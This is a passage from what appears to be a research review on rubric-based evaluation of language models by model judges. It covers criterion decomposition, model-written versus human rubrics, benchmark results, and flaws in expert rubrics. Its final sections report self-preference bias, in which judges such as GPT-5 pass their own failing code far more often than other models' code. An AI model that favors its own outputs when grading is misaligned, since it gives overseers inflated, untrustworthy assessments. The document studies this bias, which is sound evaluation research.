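Splitting tends to produce criteria that pass and fail together, which can count one fault several times. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric prefers the wrong output. In a simplified case, there are $m$ equally informative criteria and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The bound then depends on the number of criteria only through

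$$
m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r},
$$

which we can read as the number of independent criteria that would be equally useful. With 20 criteria and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more criteria of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The full method therefore adjusts the weights so that a group of closely related criteria doesn't dominate the score. On one benchmark this raised accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

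The researchers tested two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, each using rubrics that it had written itself. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. PPE contains 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often the judge picked the better answer:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
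| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample outputs | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the task alone made both judges worse than no rubric. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. Some of that fall may come from ties, because an answer wins only if its rubric score is strictly higher, and two answers that meet the same generic criteria get the same score. If so, many of these rubrics were uninformative rather than misleading.

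Judges were 9 to 24 points more accurate with rubrics written using sample outputs than with rubrics written from the task alone. This is close to a direct test of overfitting, since the same model wrote criteria for the same tasks with and without outputs. If copying from outputs usually did more harm than good, we would expect accuracy to be lower with outputs. But in three of the four columns, the sample outputs only brought the judge back to roughly its accuracy without a rubric. The rest of the improvement came from splitting, filtering and weighting. Both judges are models from 2024, and newer models may write better criteria from the task alone.

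Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting can produce criteria about quirks of the sampled outputs. They guard against this with a filter for overlapping criteria and a rule for when to stop splitting. Neither would reliably catch a criterion about a quirk, because such a criterion can differ from all the others. Testing each criterion on a few outputs that the model hadn't read would be a more direct check.

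### Which outputs to compare

The choice of sample outputs made a large difference. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for JudgeBench, accuracy depended on where the samples came from:

| Source of the sample outputs | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3% |

GPT-4o apparently learned less from its own outputs than from Gemini's. Shared omission could explain this, since GPT-4o's outputs will tend to lack whatever GPT-4o doesn't think of. Alternatively, Gemini's outputs may have contained correct answers to JudgeBench's maths and coding questions that GPT-4o couldn't work out. A criterion copied from such an output would work like an answer key, which is useful on JudgeBench but wouldn't help much with the breakfast question.

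*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on comparing answers that are already very good, because a rubric used in training has to keep distinguishing between answers as the model improves. GPT-4.1 reads two answers and the current rubric, looks for differences between the answers, and revises the rubric to reflect them. When this process is repeated, each round compares the two answers that score highest under the latest rubric. In one case, two answers about a seriously ill patient were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

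The researchers then tested the rubrics on 1,000 prompts, using pairs of answers from a stronger model and pairs from a weaker one. Ties counted as errors:

| Rubric | Pairs of stronger answers | Pairs of weaker answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the task alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% |
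| Revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised with four pairs from a wider range of models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing very good answers mostly helped the rubrics separate other good answers. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and supplied the preferences used to test them. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of the revisions. The rubrics therefore became better at expressing GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's.

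The training results are more independent, because HealthBench's physicians wrote the criteria for the final test. A model trained with prompt-only rubrics scored 0.300. Training with revised rubrics gave a score of 0.291 when the revision used one pair of outputs from the weaker Gemini model, 0.316 when it used one pair from the stronger one, and 0.351 when it used four pairs from a wider range of models.

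Rubricon's biggest gain, by contrast, came from deliberately bad answers. The two findings are compatible, since Rubricon's drafts had already drawn on five strong outputs and may have lacked criteria for plain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that penalties and prohibitions came slightly more often from the weaker Gemini model's answers, and finer subdivisions of existing criteria from the stronger one's. An evaluator would probably want both good and bad outputs in the sample.

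### Learning criteria from thousands of comparisons

A criterion that fits two outputs by accident is unlikely to help with thousands of others. Sun and colleagues use this in Support Vector Rubrics. They started with about 36,600 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose the better of two outputs. A model proposed criteria that distinguished the chosen output from the rejected one, and the researchers merged these into a shared bank. They then trained a small program to select criteria for a given prompt and learned a weight for each criterion.

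The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the hardest cases determine the boundary between two classes. After each round of training, the system picks the pairs of answers that it ranks wrongly or only just correctly. A model then writes new answers to the prompts for these pairs, each plausible but worse than the chosen answer, and proposes criteria for the failures this exposes. The system also drops criteria that have little influence or duplicate others.

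For a new prompt, the program selects six criteria from the bank before it receives any answers. The bank was informed by outputs, but the selection depends only on the prompt, so nobody can tailor the criteria to the answers being evaluated.

With these criteria, the judge chose correctly on 82.8% of the pairs in RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using criteria it wrote itself and 83.1% using criteria that people had written for each task. The largest remaining gap was on safety, where the judge scored 83.8% with these criteria and 92.5% with the human-written ones, because people were better at capturing rare distinctions such as when a model should refuse. We might expect this from a bank built mostly from common differences.

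The overall result may be somewhat inflated. RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, according to Tkachenko and colleagues. Sun and colleagues removed the nearly 5% of training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a test set. This should eliminate copied text, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' tastes. A test on preferences from an unrelated group of people would be more convincing.

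### Pooling points from several reports

Evaluators can also combine points from different outputs, so that one report may supply a point that another lacks. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this for computer-science questions. Claude Opus 4 helped extract the important points from a pool of reports on each question, and the researchers merged these points into a rubric of what an answer should contain.

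Five experts each took five questions. For each question, they read and ranked three reports, then ranked three rubrics by usability and coverage of the important content. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons. Rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%, and human-written rubrics from an earlier benchmark won 28%.

This result shows only which rubrics the experts preferred, and the setup may have favored the pooled ones. Ranking rubrics by coverage favors long lists. The experts had also just read reports on the same question, so they may have valued points they recognized, much as the dietitians began asking for formatting after they had seen it.

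Hwang and colleagues also compared scores from the pooled rubrics with experts' own ratings of how fully each report covered the topic. The scores and ratings agreed on which report was better, or on a tie, for 58% of the 60 pairs where experts had picked familiar questions and 60% of the 75 pairs where they had written the questions themselves. The samples were small, but experts can evidently prefer a rubric and still disagree with many of the resulting scores.

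## How good criteria are when a model writes them from the task alone

A model that never sees the outputs can't copy their features into its criteria, which is partly why Szymanski and colleagues recommend having models write criteria before seeing any outputs. But criteria written this way can still have other flaws. When Shen and colleagues had two models write rubrics from the task alone, both models judged less accurately with these rubrics than with no rubric.

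### The gap on RubricBench

RubricBench (Zhang et al., March 2026) tests criteria written from the task alone by varying only the source of the rubric. A judge picked the better output in each of 1,147 pairs under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the same model had written from the instruction, and with a rubric from human annotators. Each pick was scored against the human preference recorded in the pair's source dataset.

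Two annotators each drafted a rubric without seeing the outputs, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. The table shows how often each judge picked the output that people preferred:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
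| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |

No model except DeepSeek gained more than 7 points from its own rubrics. Switching to the human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Overfitting to outputs can't explain this gap, because the models hadn't seen any outputs when they wrote their rubrics.

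Human rubrics also outperformed Gemini's when people applied them, so the way model judges read the criteria doesn't explain the gap. On a sample of 100 pairs, two people agreed with the recorded preference 92% of the time using the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time using Gemini's. When Gemini applied the rubrics to the same sample, it agreed 83% and 54% of the time, respectively.

More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time when it sampled 4 rubrics per task and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Two rounds of refinement changed its accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

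The comparison slightly favors the human rubrics, which had two authors and a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also checked some of them against outputs from outside the benchmark. Sampling 32 rubrics or revising its own gives a model some of the same advantages, but neither made a difference.

### When the right answer isn't what the user asked for

In two of the paper's examples, a model's rubric reverses the correct verdict. In one, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases". SQL has too many features for a short program to handle every case.

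The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, state which queries the code supports, and implement those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases". It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention. The model's rubric favors an answer that falsely presents a partial converter as complete over one that explains the problem and proposes a limited version.

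This example is not clear-cut, because Zhang and colleagues describe the honest answer's code as functional but elsewhere describe an answer to the same request that has only comments where the conversion code should be. If this is the same answer, it is honest but does little of the requested work.

In the other example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% and calculates a result. If the user means a single deposit with yearly compounding, that result would be

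$$
120{,}000 \times 1.03^{30} \approx 291{,}000,
$$

whereas a rate of 5% would give about 519,000. The human rubric requires the answer to notice that the rate is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so it rewards the guess and penalizes the question.

People could reasonably disagree with the human rubric. An answer that showed results for rates of 3% and 5% and then asked for the actual rate might be more useful than one that only asked, but it would probably fail the criterion against guessing. The model's rubric is still worse, because it has no criterion for the missing rate.

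In both examples, the model's criteria treat a good answer as one that does what the prompt says. The criteria that models wrote in the 2024 study with dietitians and teachers also mostly restated the prompt. Such criteria are useful when the request is sensible, but they fail when the answer should correct the request, ask for more information or refuse.

The safety pairs fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right output on 25.3% of them when using its own rubrics and 91.3% when using the human rubrics. For one request for graphic content about a real celebrity, the model's rubric required the details, while the human one required a refusal. However, safety pairs make up only 7% of RubricBench, and without them the gap for Gemini 3 Flash would still be about 24 points.

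### Missed criteria and extra criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's criteria directly with the human ones. They measured recall, the share of human criteria that the model's rubric also contains, and what they call the "hallucination rate", the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion. A model judged which criteria matched, and its judgments agreed with people's on 79% of a sample of 200.

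| Method of writing the rubric | Criteria per task | Recall | "Hallucination rate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The low recall is a weakness. Even CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people wrote, missed nearly half of the human criteria. But matching was strict. For example, a human criterion about Markdown structure didn't match a model's criterion about general quality, so some of the "missed" criteria may have had vaguer counterparts among the model's criteria.

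The "hallucination rate" is much harder to interpret, because it counts every criterion the annotators didn't list, whether or not it is sensible. Suppose the human rubric has 5 criteria and a model writes 15, including all 5 of the human ones. Its "hallucination rate" is 10/15, or 67%, even if the other 10 are sensible. That is close to the figures for the longer rubrics in the table. A second dietitian's protein minimum would also count as a hallucination if the first dietitian hadn't set one.

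Another measurement in the paper suggests that most of the extra criteria are at least relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for the task, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The models' share of irrelevant criteria is higher, but far below 70%.

Extra criteria can still do harm. If an answer gets credit for ten minor things, a failure on the one thing that matters may not change the verdict. Asking for longer rubrics could therefore improve recall without improving accuracy.

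### Whether the hard pairs exaggerate the gap

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs whose presentation misleads judges, so a model that writes criteria about thoroughness or structure will tend to do badly on them. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is often the more thorough one.

The result is still meaningful despite the filter. The researchers chose the pairs before the annotators wrote any rubrics, so they couldn't have picked pairs on which the human rubrics happened to work. A rubric is also most useful on hard pairs, since a judge can often get the easy ones right without it.

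Support Vector Rubrics, a system that Sun and colleagues built, nearly matched the human rubrics on RubricBench by selecting criteria from a bank based on people's preferences for other prompts. So the low scores don't mean that criteria have to come from people who have studied each task. The result suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of what people value in an answer, which they can learn from other tasks.

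### Showing the model rubrics for similar questions

RubricRAG provides some of this knowledge by searching for similar questions that already have human-written rubrics and showing them to the model. Dhole tested the method on 300 HealthBench questions with Qwen3-14B as the rubric writer. A judge scored one physician-written answer per question, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric.

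The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The average score from the physicians' rubrics was 0.366.

| What the model saw besides the question | Rank correlation | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random questions with their rubrics | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| 20 similar questions with their rubrics | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning switched off | 0.545 | 0.408 |

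Of the rise in correlation from 0.426 to 0.545, random examples account for 0.040 and switching off the model's reasoning for 0.050. Choosing similar questions instead of random ones added only 0.029, which could be chance with 300 questions. These correlations are across different questions, so they don't show whether a rubric can rank several answers to the same question.

One of the paper's cases suggests why even random examples helped. A woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria. Five have positive weights totalling 17, including 5 points for recommending an immediate transfer. The other five have negative weights totalling −17, but the model worded them as things a good answer does, such as not playing down the urgency.

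The judge adds up the weights of all the criteria that an answer meets. An answer that does everything right therefore scores

$$
\frac{17 - 17}{17} = 0,
$$

while an answer that meets the five positive criteria and makes all five mistakes scores 1. With similar rubrics to look at, the model made this error in only one of its five negative criteria, and a perfect answer would score 47/57, or about 0.82. If the error is common, it would explain why the average score without examples was below zero. A program or a second model could easily check for it.

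The content also improved, but by less. Under the stricter of two thresholds for a match, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%. In the labour example, the new criteria include monitoring the mother and baby and preparing for transport, but they still omit what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first, which the physicians' rubric covers. Several criteria also reward recommending a transfer or penalize failing to, so the same advice counts several times.

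### Training a model to write rubrics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, trained models to write rubrics without asking people to grade anything. They started with Qwen3 models and about 207,000 existing and newly generated examples of rubrics. The models then improved through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better attempts:

1. The model in training writes eight rubrics for a question.
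2. A fixed model writes one answer for each rubric, aiming to satisfy it.
3. The fixed model then scores all the answers with all the rubrics.
4. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also does well under the other rubrics.

If $s_{ij}$ is the score that rubric $j$ gives to the answer written for rubric $i$, $P_j$ is the highest score possible under rubric $j$, and $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, the main part of the reward is

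$$
r_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}.
$$

Suppose one rubric for the breakfast question asks only about sugar, a second about fibre and allergens, and a third about all three, with equal weights throughout. An answer that covers only sugar scores 1, 0 and 1/3 on these rubrics, so the sugar rubric gets a reward of about 0.44, their average. An answer that covers all three topics scores 1 on every rubric, so the broadest rubric gets a reward of 1. Additional, smaller rewards favor rubrics that separate the answers, and a penalty discourages duplicate criteria.

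This process encourages the model to combine in one rubric the criteria it would otherwise spread over several, but it can't easily teach the model a criterion that none of its rubrics contain. If only one of the eight rubrics required a warning about insulin and low blood sugar, the other seven would give no extra credit to an answer with the warning.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 700 questions in health, finance, law and web research. A judge ranked answers from eight models, once with a generated rubric and once with the expert's. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.457 when the largest trained model, GenRubric-14B, wrote the rubric, compared with 0.178 for an ordinary Qwen3-14B, 0.406 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.434 for GPT-5.2.

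Length may explain part of this. GenRubric-14B's rubrics averaged 1,266 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 647. Among the seven general-purpose models tested, the three that wrote the longest rubrics also had the highest correlations. A longer rubric makes ties less likely and covers more of what an expert might list, though Chen and colleagues note that length isn't enough by itself.

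All the models were worse at telling good answers apart. Among the three answers that the expert's rubric scored highest, the correlation fell to 0.171 for GPT-5.2 and 0.179 for GenRubric-14B. Some decline is natural, since answers of similar quality are harder to rank, but it also means that much of the agreement on all eight answers came from the easier task of separating strong models from weak ones.

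The general-purpose models in RubricBench and the GenRubric study date from early 2026 or before. Models have improved a lot since, so the gap of 22 to 28 points may have narrowed. But the Opus 5 criteria that Skalnes and colleagues tested in October 2026 still left out much of what physicians wanted, so newer models haven't closed the gap on health questions.

### Whether one fixed list could work for every task

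A team could avoid writing new criteria for each task by using one general list, with items such as accuracy and clarity. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, offer a theorem against this. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the scores that an output gets on any finite list of criteria, and let $R$ be its true quality. The theorem states that for every such list there is some $R$ for which

$$
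\operatorname{Cov}\left(R,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i + \beta\right) = 0
$$

whatever weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $\beta$ we choose. In other words, no weighted score based on the list is correlated with quality at all.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take four equally likely answers about the cereal and a rubric that checks only for allergens:

| Answer | Names the allergens | Suggests a low-sugar substitute |
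| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

If the user cares only about sugar, half of the answers that pass the allergen check are good, as are half of those that fail it, so changing the weight of the allergen criterion can't help identify good answers.

In the general proof, we subtract the average from each criterion's scores and treat the results as a vector with one entry for each possible output. These $n$ vectors span at most $n$ dimensions. There are far more possible outputs than criteria, so some direction is at right angles to all $n$ vectors, and we can choose $R$ to point that way.

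The theorem shows that the list fails for some $R$, but not that anyone would ever want that $R$. For a list with accuracy, clarity and safety on it, the $R$ in the proof might be absurd, such as whether the answer has an even number of letters. The theorem also covers only weighted sums, so it doesn't apply to rules such as "fail any answer that gives dangerous advice".

The theorem also applies to criteria written for a single task. Such a list is still finite, and the task has many possible answers, so the list again misses some $R$ completely. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model can escape the problem by generating new criteria for each task, but only as an informal conjecture. It assumes that the model finds the right criteria, and RubricBench shows how often models don't. They also state that their theorems explain how fixed criteria can fail and don't refute how well such criteria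 perform in practice. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues goes further than this, crediting Gupta and colleagues with showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex measures of quality.

Experiments give a better reason to write criteria for each task. Dhole had judges choose between a physician's answer and one that a model had written to fit criteria from unrelated questions. The judges chose the physician's answer more often when using criteria that physicians had written for that question than when using 37 criteria shared across many questions or 5 general ones. Both answers often passed the more general criteria, which led to ties.

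### Whether expert rubrics are a good standard

The RubricRAG and GenRubric studies treat the expert's rubric as correct, so a low correlation could also mean that the expert's rubric is poor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored the answers with rubrics from legal experts or picked the better of two answers at a time.

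| | Expert rubrics | Pairwise comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgements that favor the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it was for any single judgement. Yang and colleagues pooled many judgements per task before calculating the correlations, and pooling can turn a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons. The majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right about 93% of the time if each lawyer were right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time.

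A bigger problem is that the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have done well just by preferring long answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating new versions of the lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones. In 300 comparisons repeated with these versions, the share that favored the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the share for answers of equal length would be halfway between, at 57.0%. That is not far from the 54.2% for rubrics, although it comes from a smaller set of pairs and only 12 lawyers.

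A longer legal answer may be better, since it has room for exceptions and edge cases. But we can't tell from this study how much of the lawyers' preference was for substance.

The expert rubrics may also have measured something other than what the prompts changed. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, answers from different levels got the same score. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that the prompts raised or lowered every quality together, while real answers differ in which legal issues they address, which a rubric can detect. It adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. JudgmentBench therefore shows that these rubrics missed most of an artificial difference in quality, but it doesn't show that expert rubrics are generally poor.

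This criticism has little force against RubricBench, which used human preferences as the reference rather than the human rubrics. The human rubrics predicted those preferences far better than the models' rubrics did.

### Flaws in criteria that experts wrote

Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In the labour example, the physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help with prolonged labour and takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had two different techniques in mind, but a judge could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence.

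RIFT, short for "rubric failure taxonomy", names the common types of mistake. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine, shown here with invented examples for the breakfast question:

| Type of failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subjective | The answer gives good advice |
| Ungrounded | The sugar figures are correct, but the rubric doesn't give the right ones |
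| Non-atomic | One criterion sets limits for sugar, fibre and protein |
| Missing criteria | The rubric has nothing on allergens, which the user asked about |
| Misaligned | The answer explains how factories make the cereal |
| Rigid | The answer recommends bran, although eggs would also do |
| Redundant | One criterion requires low sugar and another penalizes high sugar |
| Hackable | The answer earns a point for each nutrient it names |
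| Miscalibrated weights | Opening with a verdict is worth 5 points and the sugar limit 1 |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied an earlier, eight-type version of the list to the 1,135 criteria from physicians in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. These figures depend heavily on the model. Across five models, the share of criteria flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%.

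Models may also report flaws in criteria that are sound. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of unaltered expert rubrics and versions in which they had planted a flaw. It judged only 18% of the unaltered rubrics sound. Some of the unaltered rubrics may have had real flaws, but probably not four out of five.

Dixit and Hosseini have stronger evidence that non-atomic criteria affect scores, because they changed the criteria and graded the same answers again. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it gets only 2 if the criterion is split into three worth 2 points each. In conversations with this type of criterion, splitting lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on which models answered and judged.

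Splitting every such criterion across the benchmark, including those that require all the items on a list, lowered the average scores of six models by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change their ranking. The flaw therefore matters more for judging whether a model is good enough than for finding the best one. The split version isn't necessarily more accurate, because the physician may have meant that one warning sign was enough.

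Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics give more points to less essential criteria than to more essential ones. But a panel of five expert characters, all played by GPT-5.5, decided which criteria were essential. On RubricBench, models often missed the criteria that people considered most important, so when GPT-5.5 disagrees with an expert about what matters, the expert may well be right.

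## Models that judge their own outputs or write their own standards

The model that writes or applies a rubric has often produced some of the outputs being judged. This can raise its score even when its work is no better.

### Four routes to an undeserved pass

Suppose a model answers the breakfast question by recommending a granola with 30% of the daily value for added sugar. There are four ways in which this answer could get a better score than it deserves:

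| What goes wrong | Breakfast example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model misjudges its own output under someone else's rubric | The dietitian's limit is 20%, but the model passes its own granola | A different judge |
| A model writes criteria that its own outputs happen to meet | The model's rubric asks for fibre and ignores sugar, so even a perfect judge passes the granola | A different author for the criteria |
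| A related model writes the criteria or judges | A smaller model from the same developer overlooks the sugar too | A model from another family |
| Unrelated models make the same mistake | Models from three developers all treat granola as healthy | A person or a factual check |

The categories can overlap. In Rubricon, the model that wrote the rubrics also supplied the strong examples, and a related model acted as the judge. It is also not always clear which models are related, since developers may train one model on another's outputs.

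### Telling self-preference from a correct verdict

A judge that ranks its own output first may be right. To find out, we need a reference judgement that doesn't depend on the judge. We also need to know how the judge scores other models' outputs, because a judge that overrates all outputs equally isn't favoring its own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine the two in one measure. They look only at criteria that an output fails according to the reference, and count how often the judge passes it anyway. Then

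$$
\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.
$$

If a judge passes 30 of 100 failures in its own outputs and 20 of 100 in other models' outputs, the ratio is 1.5. If it passes 30 of 100 in both, the ratio is 1, and the judge is lenient but does not favor its own outputs. The researchers exclude models related to the judge from the denominator and calculate a separate ratio for them.

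A judge could also favor itself by failing good work from other models, which the ratio doesn't count. And the ratio can't show whether a model benefits from having written the criteria, because every verdict may be correct even if it does.

To test whether a model benefits from writing the rubric, we could keep the judge fixed and change the rubric. Suppose models A and B both score 60 under an expert's rubric, but under a rubric written by A, A scores 80 and B scores 70. A's rubric raises both scores, but it raises A's by 10 points more. This could still be fair if A's rubric rewards something good that the expert left out, so an expert would have to read the criteria that produced the difference.

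Chen and colleagues' GenRubric study has most of what such a test needs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote rubrics for it, and each also wrote one of the eight answers that the judge ranked for every question.

### Self-preference when a program knows the answer

Pombal and colleagues used twelve models as both authors of outputs and judges. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they turned each software test into a yes/no criterion. The judge had to decide whether the code would pass the test, and running the code gave the right answer. The table shows six of the judges:

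| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it judged more than a third of its own failing code to be correct. These errors had little effect on its overall accuracy because its code failed few tests.

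Subtler mistakes probably explain some of GPT-5's original ratio of 20, but not all of it. GPT-5 writes better code, so any judge would miss more of its mistakes. To check how much this mattered, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they report for it, though in the easiest group it passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as often as those of Qwen 3 235B.

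That still doesn't explain why it happens. A model that misread the problem when it wrote the code may misread it again as a judge, and so pass its own bug without recognizing the code as its own or favoring it in the ordinary sense. The effect on the score is the same as with favoritism, but hiding the author's identity or telling the judge to be impartial wouldn't fix a misreading.

Some evidence points to recognition. The researchers asked nine of the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. However, the outputs a model recognizes may also be its most typical ones, which are the most likely to contain its usual misunderstandings. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes an output's style but not its errors.

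Judges may also prefer text from their own model because its wording is familiar. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on the risks of evaluating search systems with language models, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this preference "LLM narcissism" and attribute it to judges giving higher scores to text they would have been likely to produce. Pombal and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, although it was close to 1 on their other two benchmarks.

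The effect was much weaker on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this was based on only 7 undeserved passes out of 32 failures. The judges also passed most failures regardless of which model wrote the output. For example, Gemma 3 27B passed 95% of its own failures and 88% of other models'. For simple rules like these, a developer would do better to check outputs with code than to look for an unbiased judge.

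More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The format of the evaluation mattered more. Self-preference was clearly stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they applied yes/no criteria, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognize its own output next to another model's.

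### Self-preference on medical answers

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency.

On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points and underrated GPT-5's by 12.5. Under the reference, GPT-5 was 23.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 4B. With Gemma 3 4B as the judge, the lead would almost disappear:

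$$
23.5 - (10.9 + 12.5) = 0.1.
$$

Gemma 3 4B appears to favor models from its own family. It overrated its larger family members, whose answers were among the better ones, by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but the two Llama models by only 0.5 and 1.6. A weak judge tends to bring scores closer together because it misses both good points and faults, but that would have helped the Llama models even more than Gemma 3 4B itself, since their answers scored lower than its own under the reference.

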